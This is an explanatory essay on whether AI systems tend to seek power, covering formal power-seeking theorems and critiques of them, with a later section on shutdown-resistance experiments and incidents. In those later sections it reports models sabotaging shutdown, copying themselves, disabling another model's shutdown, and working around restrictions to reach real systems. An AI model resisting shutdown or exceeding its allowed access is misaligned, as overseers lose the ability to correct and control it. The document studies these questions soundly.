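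Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that an agent with no concern for humanity will obviously treat people badly. How much the agent cares about each region is an input to the model, and the agent's designers presumably choose it. If they made the human region matter most, the same theorems would imply that the agent would tend to move resources into it. The outcome could still be bad, because the agent would arrange the region to suit its own preferences, which might differ from the residents'. But the danger would then come from the particular goal the designers chose, and the theorems don't show that designers would choose a bad one.

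### Rewards, discounting and power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to make a claim that holds for nearly all goals. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent's action determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state.

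The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is. A reward t steps away counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its full value. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its value, and if γ is 0.99, for about 90 percent. As γ approaches 1, the rewards the agent collects along the way matter less compared with those it collects where it settles.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected total of discounted rewards. Let V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) stand for that total when the agent starts in state s with reward function R. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as:

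POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Power is therefore the reward per step an agent could expect to achieve from a state, averaged over many possible goals.

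Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can immediately move to any of three states, and stay in the one with the highest reward, has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

### What "most reward functions" means

In the theorems, a result that holds for "most" reward functions holds for most ways of assigning the same values to different outcomes, which is a count and not a probability. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values death at 10, the cherry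 at 5 and the apple at 0. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so escaping is best in the other four.

An act is optimal for most reward functions, in this sense, if for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its numbers favour that act as favour the alternative. This comparison counts every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice, and add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

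With "most" defined this way, they prove two results for every discount rate:

- States with more options have more power. If everything the agent could do from state B has a counterpart that it could do from state A, once we relabel some states, then A has at least as much power as B for most distributions of rewards.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one part contains a relabelled copy of the other. Going to the larger part is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements as going to the smaller one.

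Few environments contain such exact copies. The paper's main theorem therefore considers an extremely patient agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. For such an agent, only the states or cycles of states where it could remain forever need to match. When one set of these is larger than another, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave is usually only one of many places where it could remain forever, so avoiding shutdown earns more reward under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible."

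Seeking power is sometimes suboptimal, so these results are not true merely by definition. In one small environment the researchers describe, going one way gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going the other gives it 2/3. If each state's reward is an independent random draw, the way with more power is optimal only a third of the time, because for most rewards it is the longer route to the state the agent is trying to reach.

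### How the count depends on dividing up the states

Suppose a very patient agent can reach three lasting states if it stays on and one if it shuts down. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4.

Suppose we replace the shutdown state with ten harmless ones, such as counting sheep forever or counting goats forever. There are now 13 lasting states, and the best one is among the original three in only 3 cases in 13, or about 23 percent. The strong tendency to avoid retirement has become a strong tendency to accept it, although the agent's other options are the same as before.

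Thorstad develops this idea into an objection about threat durability, his term for whether a danger would survive an easy fix. He imagines designers replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about keeping options open implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If defenders accept this, designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but thinks it gives up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

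The answer is better than Thorstad allows, because we can still count after grouping similar states. If the agent values the ten harmless states exactly alike, they share a single draw, and staying on is again best in 3 cases in 4. An agent that wants to cure a disease would have no reason to prefer counting goats to counting sheep, and would regard both as little better than being off. Real machines also need electricity, so an agent that did want to count sheep forever would have a reason to secure its power supply before it started. Thorstad's model avoids this problem by stipulating that nothing can remove the agent from Dreamland.

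So Dreamland probably wouldn't make a real system safe. But grouping the states requires an assumption about what the agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one. Tarsney similarly argues that results that rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

### Procedures that don't maximize

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Of all the power-seeking theorems, theirs come closest to a formal version of the robustness claim, because they apply to many ways of making decisions, all of which share a property called retargetability.

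Think of a decision procedure as a machine with a setting, θ, such as a utility function or a reward function. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about one of the outcomes in set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to another set, B, if there is a rearrangement φ such that:

whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ)

A single rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. In the Pac-Man example, A contains death and B contains the two fruits. If a maximizer prefers death, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it prefer the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes it prefer the apple. Each setting that favours death therefore corresponds to two different settings that favour survival. In general, if n rearrangements turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and no two produce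 the same setting, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

When B contains n copies of A, the result covers agents that:

- choose an option with the highest expected utility
- choose an option with the lowest expected utility
- choose better options with exponentially higher probability, but sometimes choose worse ones (Boltzmann rationality)
- draw a few options at random and choose the best of them
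- choose at random among all options that are good enough (satisficing)
- choose at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best tenth (quantilizing).

A further theorem extends the power-seeking result to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options, such as settling for a good enough option. This answers the objection that only perfect maximizers seek power.

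The table applies several procedures to the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. The satisficer accepts anything worth at least 3.

| Procedure | Settings that favour survival | Ties | Settings that favour death | Average chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Minimizing | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Boltzmann rationality | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
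| Satisficing | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Choosing an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last column is the same in every row because death is one of three outcomes, and none of these procedures treats an outcome differently because of its name. Averaged over all six settings, each procedure must therefore pick each outcome a third of the time. Pac-Man tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, and the tendency would be the same if he didn't care about anything and picked an outcome at random.

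This explains why the theorem is so general and why its generality is less alarming than it sounds. People fear an agent that steers toward power and works around obstacles. Under the theorem, an agent that picks outcomes at random also counts as tending to seek power, but nobody would expect it to resist an engineer determined to shut it down.

### What retargetability still assumes

Some procedures are not retargetable, such as one that always chooses death, whatever its setting, or a machine that always shuts down when asked. Turner and Tadepalli list the shutdown machine among the cases their results don't cover, along with AI systems whose goals suit people.

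What the procedure can be retargeted toward also matters. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. A procedure that is retargetable over immediate actions tends to choose one of the other four, so the player tends to die. For the player to tend to survive, the procedure has to be retargetable over eventual outcomes, which generally requires planning or learning from long experience.

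Turner and Tadepalli apply this idea to training. They imagine a training algorithm that can explore several rooms of the game, with a reward for each item the player holds at the end. The first room has a key, and another has a sword. If the key is worth more, the algorithm may produce a player that stays in the first room, but swapping the two rewards produces one that leaves to get the sword. An early algorithm called DQN can't do this, because it never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, and that today's agents seem harmless partly because they can't yet learn the complicated plans that seeking power requires.

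Agents have become much more capable since 2022, so that reassurance is weaker now. But retargetability is a property of the training process. If developers can steer that process toward almost any outcome, they can also steer it toward outcomes that leave people in control, provided they know which rewards would do that. The theorem only counts the possible settings, so it can't be used to predict which one developers will choose.

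### From reward to what an agent learned

The theorems about optimal policies also assume that a trained agent pursues the reward it was trained on. Turner came to reject this assumption. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli summarizes his argument that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. For example, a robot rewarded for clean rooms might have learned to wipe any flat surface.

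Turner has since written that both papers make this mistake, the 2019 paper very strongly and the 2022 paper less so. He now considers the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. But he still finds the later results informative about systems that make decisions based on particular consequences, such as how many diamonds there will be.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to prove a result about trained agents without assuming that they pursue the training reward. Their argument has four steps:

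1. The agent learns some goal in training, which they model as a reward function. It need not be the one the developers used.
2. The candidates are all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Krakovna and Kramar call these the training-compatible goal set.
3. The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of the new states makes no difference to what was optimal in training, so every rearrangement is also in the set.
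4. In the new situation, the agent can shut down or do something else. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to gives another compatible goal, and that one favours staying on.

If there are n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

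The swap works because shutdown gives its reward only once in this model, while the agent can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. With γ at 0.9, staying in a state forever is worth ten times that state's reward, so the reward for shutdown would have to be at least ten times as large to match it. Turner and colleagues instead treat shutdown as a state that gives its reward at every step, forever.

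Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the goals compatible with training, there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, the agent is patient, and the new situation is completely separate from training. The assumption about negative rewards matters because if every step gives a negative reward, being off may be the agent's best state, since it stops the losses.

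The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest to accept, and the paper's own example, the game CoinRun, counts against it. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. If training had fixed the agent's goal only for the old levels and left the value it gave each new state to chance, there would have been no reason to expect it to run to the end of the new levels. It had apparently learned a general goal that also applied to new levels, such as "go to the end of the level", which was not what its designers wanted but was far from random.

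### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that even if trained agents do avoid shutdown, this doesn't give the argument for catastrophe what it needs, which is a reason to expect agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity. He calls this problem premise shifting. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the agent would try to in the first place.

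Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They offer no proof, and say that nobody yet formally understands whether or when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Their definition of power doesn't settle this question, because an agent has power in their sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals. Thorstad points out that those goals could be to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

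Defenders can reply that the theorems only have to supply one part of the argument. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that AI systems which plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power by default. If we already had reason to think that a very capable system had such an objective, people would want to turn it off. A theorem showing that most objectives favour staying on would then be relevant, because people would be an obstacle to the system's objective.

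This reply makes the theorems useful, but only as support for a conditional claim. Someone still has to show that the system's objective is bad enough, and that disempowering people is a better way for the system to avoid being shut down than alternatives such as becoming indispensable.

### When counting goals says something about trained agents

Thorstad's most fundamental objection is what he calls the motivational inertness of involution. An involution rearranges values by swapping pairs of them, such as the values of death and the cherry. An agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do from how it would act with rearranged values. Counting such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with those other values.

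Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of someone who prefers robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been that person. He could also blackmail or murder her. Adding these options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the values that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

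One reply is that AI training could make power-seeking goals more likely than a simple count of possible goals suggests. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with a misaligned goal that extends far beyond its immediate task would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high reward, and training would reinforce the misaligned goal. If so, training would favour such goals rather than pick goals at random. Thorstad, by contrast, expects that a superintelligent system could see that removing itself was better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning or training data were far from perfect.

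We can put both views in terms of odds. Suppose there are n training-compatible goals that avoid shutdown for every one that accepts it. Suppose also that training is w times as likely to produce any particular goal that accepts shutdown as any particular goal that avoids it. The odds that the trained agent avoids shutdown are then n to w. With n = 9:

- If training has no preference between goals, w is 1 and the agent avoids shutdown 90 percent of the time, as the count suggests.
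- If training strongly favours goals that accept shutdown, with w at 81, the agent avoids shutdown only 10 percent of the time.
- If training favours goals that avoid shutdown, with w at 1/9, the agent avoids shutdown about 99 percent of the time.

Counting possible goals is therefore informative when the training data don't settle a question and we have no reason to think training favours one kind of answer. That could happen if an agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training and no general lesson it learned applies. Counting could also be informative if n were too large for any plausible bias in training to outweigh. But a very large n usually comes from dividing the world into very many states, and Dreamland shows how easily a different division can reverse the result.

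Otherwise we have to estimate w, which takes evidence about what training instils. Theorems about rearranged rewards can't provide that evidence, but they do give developers a reason to look for it, especially for situations that training doesn't cover. As Thorstad says, theorems that assume little about an AI system's designers show at most that the designers should exercise some judgment.

### Verdict for reward maximizers and trained policies

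- Goal Realization holds for patient reward maximizers, as long as the count treats outcomes as different only where the agent would. Having more lasting states to choose from usually allows an agent to earn more reward, and being off usually leaves it with only one.
- Goal Pursuit holds with added premises. Optimal policies avoid shutdown for most reward functions, in the sense of "most" that counts rearrangements. For trained policies, we also need to assume that training instils a goal about outcomes, that the policy is competent enough to act on it, and that training doesn't favour goals that accept shutdown strongly enough to outweigh the count.
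- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not follow from any of these theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest, but only for an agent that cares too little about the region where people live. The later theorems are about keeping options open, and getting from there to disempowerment takes a separate argument about what the agent wants and what people could do to stop it.

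## Systems that "want" things only in how they behave

A trained policy may not maximize anything, and its inner workings may not reveal whether it has a goal. One way around both problems is to define wanting entirely by behaviour. In 2023, Nate Soares proposed that an AI system wants an outcome if it keeps reorienting toward that outcome whatever obstacles appear, and so brings it about from many different starting points. We don't ordinarily think that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to say it had a goal if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

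Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the same sense in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Learning to Want*, part of the book's online resources, they explain that an AI that "wants" something will reliably steer the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. They expect that building AI systems able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those systems want things.

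### Why long tasks might require wanting

Soares claims that the ability to carry out long tasks and wanting, in this sense, are nearly the same thing. His argument has four steps:

1. A long task in the real world involves surprises, such as experiments that give unexpected results.
2. Nobody can write a complete plan in advance, because a plan that covered every possible surprise would be far too large.
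3. A system that took up a new target after each surprise would rarely reach the one it started with.
4. So a system that reliably completes long tasks must be good at getting past obstacles and returning to its target, which is what wanting means here.

The longer the task, the better a system has to be at getting past obstacles. If a task involves 50 independent obstacles and a system gets past each 90 percent of the time, it will finish about one attempt in 200. If it gets past each 99 percent of the time, it will finish about 60 percent of its attempts.

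Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system need not pursue the target its developers trained it on. An alien watching early humans might have concluded that they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. Humans later invented birth control, which showed that they had been pursuing good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. If an AI system is similar, its developers may discover its real target only after it has become very good at removing obstacles, including anyone who tries to switch it off.

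One reader of Soares's argument asked what follows if it is true more or less by definition. A system that succeeds 95 percent of the time can be stopped only by obstacles that together arise in at most 5 percent of attempts. Such a system could still give way to people. If supervisors call a halt in one attempt in a hundred, a system that always obeys can still finish 99 percent of its tasks. Training could teach it to deal with missing files and broken tools, and also to stop when someone asks. Soares therefore needs the further premise that skill at getting past obstacles will extend to getting past people who object.

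When Soares made the argument, AI systems were poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so by his definition they want things more than their predecessors did. A critic had asked for predictions that would test the theory and offered one. The critic gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI systems could write novels that blinded readers would judge as good as a typical one from an American bookstore, and was 85 percent confident that, if so, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant replied that the real disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody knew how to measure tool-likeness.

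### Danger in the plan itself

A related argument doesn't require the machine to want anything. Yudkowsky made it in dialogues with Richard Ngo in 2021, which Rohin Shah summarized in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). Yudkowsky expects people to keep improving AI until either it destroys the world or someone uses it for an act drastic enough to stop careless developers from destroying it. In both cases the AI has to produce plans that change the world on a large scale. Such plans are "consequentialist" in the sense that the simplest way to produce them is to forecast what might happen and look for ways around obstacles.

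Suppose a system only writes plans, and someone asks it for the plan most likely to eliminate a disease within a year. Plans that secure laboratories, money and political support, or that prevent anyone from interfering, will tend to score well. The danger comes from how hard the task is and how the system searches for solutions, so it would be much the same whether a machine or a government carried out the plan. If this is right, the argument for power-seeking could work without defining "goal" for the machine, which would strongly support the robustness claim.

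Critics ask why the argument doesn't apply equally to easy tasks, and where the danger begins. One answer is that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the rest of the world. Chess is isolated from the world. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, is much harder but also isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and closely involved with the world, so on this view it might require a dangerous system.

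But a plan can be difficult and involve much of the world without being dangerous. The campaign that eradicated smallpox was hard and worldwide, and it succeeded partly because governments cooperated with it. A defender can fairly reply that people designed that campaign, and that they cared about more than the virus. That reply brings back a premise about the search, though. The argument works only if the search ranks plans almost entirely by whether they achieve the result, and if people carry out the winning plan without noticing what is wrong with it. The second condition is more likely to hold if people hand over the work to autonomous agents, as one participant in the debate expects, instead of reading plans and deciding whether to follow them.

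### Wants that a new prompt can change

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that language-model agents already adjust to obstacles, and that this kind of wanting isn't in dispute. A language model asked how to achieve a goal will propose ways that take the obstacles into account, whatever the goal is. Such a system may "want" whatever its prompt specifies, but then people can change what it wants by changing the prompt.

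Arguments for catastrophe depend on people being unable to control what an AI system wants, or to test it. Christiano's objection is that Soares's reasoning joins two claims that use different senses of "want":

- If a system achieves a long task, then the system as a whole wanted to achieve it. This is true by definition in the behavioural sense.
- If a system wants something, it will undermine the tests and safety measures that stand in its way. This is plausible for a system with a lasting want that its developers can't change, but much less so for one that takes a new target from each prompt.

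This breaks the rule that a word must keep one meaning from premises to conclusion. Christiano thinks training may well produce systems with a lasting want for reward, so he doesn't infer that advanced AI will be safe. But his prediction is about training, and it doesn't follow from the ability to do long tasks.

Another critic compared a language-model agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. People write the prompts and the surrounding software, and they can read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. The agent as a whole can then achieve something that takes months, although the language model, the part nobody fully understands, only answers the next request.

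A defender of Soares answered that wanting and controllability are separate questions. A system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want, and whose thoughts people could read, would be very safe, but it would still want things. Soares had claimed only that long tasks go with wanting, not that the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. On this view, we should first agree that capable agents will want things, then ask whether people will be able to see and choose what the agents want.

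This answer removes the equivocation, but if controllability is a separate question, the behavioural definition doesn't by itself show that such systems are dangerous. Both sides of this exchange agreed that the answer could change if agents owed most of their abilities to reinforcement learning instead of to human engineering and the imitation of human text. The defender expected that to happen, and another participant thought the gains from such training would be too tempting to resist. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the comparison with the short-sighted employee is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

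### The chess engine and the boundary of the system

A chess engine steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but it does nothing if someone overturns the board or refuses to move its pieces. One critic used this to pose a dilemma for Soares. If the engine wants to win, then knowing that a system wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world. If the engine doesn't want to win, then a system can make excellent long plans without wanting anything.

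Soares had already granted that a chess engine shows a kind of wanting, and that it differs from more capable systems only in degree. His best answer to the dilemma is that a system shows wanting only in how it handles obstacles it can recognize. The engine's obstacles are all on the board. An agent that runs a company has to deal with late deliveries, lawsuits and power cuts, and it could recognize someone who wants to shut it down as another obstacle. So the engine shows that good planning doesn't require resistance to shutdown, but it is weak evidence about systems that act in the world.

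A harder case is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It might explain how to design a fusion power plant, obtain the materials and manage the project, and then do nothing if people ignored its advice. One reply is that the oracle would have to anticipate obstacles at least as well as an agent, because it can't wait to see what happens and adapt. Its internal reasoning might then be much like an agent's. But even then, whether a system wants something in the behavioural sense depends on how people connect it to the world as well as on its reasoning.

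Whether a system behaves as if it wants something can also depend on where we draw its boundary. A language model alone may only take in text and produce text, but if we include software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out, the combined system may steer persistently toward a result. Flint's definition of optimization similarly applies to builders and bricks together, but often doesn't settle whether the parts are optimizing on their own.

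Developers could build a dangerous agent without ever training a network that has goals of its own, because each obstacle the agent fails to overcome gives them a reason to hand it more responsibility. But if we count the software around the network as part of the system, the system also includes more points at which people can intervene. If the software asks a person to approve each step, the combined system stops when the person says no. If the system also includes the person who wrote the prompt, some of its goals are that person's.

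### Whether computers can want anything

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects any talk of computers wanting things. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he describes a computer as a device that follows simple instructions, takes input and produces output. Such devices can be impossible to understand, because no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like (Rice's theorem). Fortnow argues that we shouldn't mistake this complexity for evidence of desires. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he attributes that to its training rather than to independent agency. He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

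Readers asked Fortnow whether human brains do anything other than compute, and whether following instructions at a low level could amount to agency at a higher one. The behavioural definition doesn't depend on the answers. A guided missile is dangerous to people in its path even though it has no desires. Fortnow's stronger point is that the book argues in one chapter that we can reason about AI as though it had wants, then treats it in later chapters as acting in its own self-interest. This is close to Christiano's objection, since a system can act as though it wants to finish a task without having any interests of its own.

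The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has an even stricter standard for caring. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, he says that an AI would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which would fall apart unless it kept maintaining itself. Current language models have no such body, since what they write doesn't affect whether they continue to exist. But a system could keep itself running to complete a task without caring about its existence in Di Paolo's sense. The evidence on whether systems do this comes from experiments.

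### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. The models were working through mathematics problems and had to request each new one. Partway through, they received a message that their next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

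Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews the fullest version of the study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the models were instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if that meant not finishing the task lowered its rate to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

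Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model complied at once:

| What the model was facing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| A shutdown during the task, with no instruction about it | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
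| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
| A shutdown after it had submitted its answers, with the original instructions | 100% |

The researchers counted any action other than complying as a failure, including submitting answers early or saving work, so the 7 percent in the top row doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93 percent of shutdowns. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

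The researchers conclude that the model was unsure which of two instructions to follow. In its written reasoning, it often looked for a way to finish the problems, or at least keep its progress. In 89 percent of the cases where it had been told to allow the shutdown and still didn't comply, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge or a trick.

One reader answered that the instruction wasn't very ambiguous. If a teacher tells you to take a quiz and to let anyone who asks for your pen have it, the reader argued, you don't hide the pen. The researchers compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the puzzle was to get the key without ending the game.

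The results don't rule out a weak tendency toward self-preservation. A model that resisted in one of every 1,000 runs on average would have about a 37 percent chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. The researchers also don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and when they tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own experiment, it worked less well than theirs. But the last two rows of the table are evidence against a strong drive to survive, which should show up most clearly when the model is about to be erased or has no work left to do.

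Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion, and that most of the remaining problem lay with a single model. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They are weaker as a reply to Soares, because without an instruction about shutdown the most capable models resisted most, as he would expect if ability and wanting grow together. The large differences between models that had such an instruction suggest that training and wording determine how far this tendency extends to people.

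### Two readings of the same behaviour

Palisade and Google DeepMind disagree less than the headlines suggest. A member of the Palisade team has said that the resistance to shutdown comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that the team never claimed to have found a general will to survive. The two groups still disagree about how worrying such a drive is.

One of the Google DeepMind researchers distinguishes two explanations for why a model might resist being shut down. In the narrow one, the model resists because it sees that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and only for as long as that is true. In the general one, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thinks the narrow explanation accounts for all the results. If people can choose the system's goal in each session and tell it that allowing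 shutdown always comes first, it is a powerful and dangerous tool, but not a dangerous agent in its own right.

A critic of the reanalysis replied that the narrow version is the one people have always feared. The critic argued that an AI that thinks clearly about its task can work out in each session that survival is useful, even if it has no goal that lasts between sessions. Instructions can suppress a particular behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, but nobody can list every harmful action that might help with a task. The critic also expected longer training on harder tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning.

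The two sides differ mainly on whether a model would obey a general constraint stated in plain language. Neither had tested this, but the critic doubted that telling the model to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. The researcher agreed, but blamed the strangeness of the test, in which the model couldn't tell what the user intended.

Other test prompts have supplied the goal even more forcefully. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot which copied itself to another server "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by Apollo Research in which the model was prompted to achieve its goal at all costs and told, "Nothing else matters." Hinton replied that survival would be an instrumental goal for any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals. The test supports that claim for a model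 with an overriding goal, but it doesn't show that the model would have had such a goal without the prompt.

Some results are harder to explain by the wording of a task. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models protected other models from being shut down even without such language in the prompts. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. The goal of finishing an assigned task doesn't obviously explain this. It might reflect a lasting preference, or a pattern of loyalty that the model learned from human writing and applies when a situation seems to call for it.

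### Working around restrictions outside the laboratory

In these tests, a model may think nothing real is at stake. Real incidents avoid this weakness. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. These actions included running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that was not open to it, and exceeding the limits of one of its own tools. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

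Soares described this behaviour. Claude often treated a restriction, which is an obstacle someone has put there on purpose, like any other obstacle. But we can't tell from a collection of incidents how often Claude does this, because the collection leaves out the times Claude met a restriction and stopped.

A more serious set of incidents occurred when the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 percent, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The model had been instructed to attack a network, so this rate is weak evidence about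 ordinary use.

Earlier in the year, Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later assessed the models' actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, though in some cases they tried to end the task, and they didn't conceal what they had done. But when the researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still went ahead.

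### Whether the wanting outlasts the task

None of this evidence establishes a want that outlasts the task. To show one, researchers would need to find a system that steers toward the same outcome under unrelated instructions, or that keeps steering toward it after the task is done. Google DeepMind tested for this with a shutdown after the task and found nothing. The incidents at Anthropic fit the same pattern, because the models overstepped limits to do what someone had asked. The protection of other models is the best candidate for an exception, but researchers need to test whether it reflects a lasting preference or a response to the scenario in the prompt.

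An agent that wants something only until its task ends can still do harm before then. An agent with a ten-minute task has little to gain from securing its power supply, but one told to run a company for ten years has many of the same reasons to secure it as an agent with a permanent goal. The difference is that its owner can still give it new instructions, provided it doesn't treat them as an obstacle to the old ones.

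### From overcoming obstacles to controlling resources

Even a system with a lasting want need not come into conflict with humanity. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes the power to achieve a goal despite surprises from control over the resources that people depend on. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. That person has more power in the first sense, because a breakdown won't stop them, but they don't control anything that other people need.

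Levinstein and Rushing argue that an AI system with goals will predictably seek power in the first sense, which includes surviving until it achieves its goal. This nearly follows from Soares's definition, since a system that reliably overcomes obstacles has to be ready for them. Whether it will also seek control over resources depends on its goal, its abilities and its starting position. For example, someone who wants a hundred thousand online followers could become famous, pay people, write scathing posts or take over the world, but taking over the world is rarely the best plan. An AI without a body might do better by trading with people than by fighting them.

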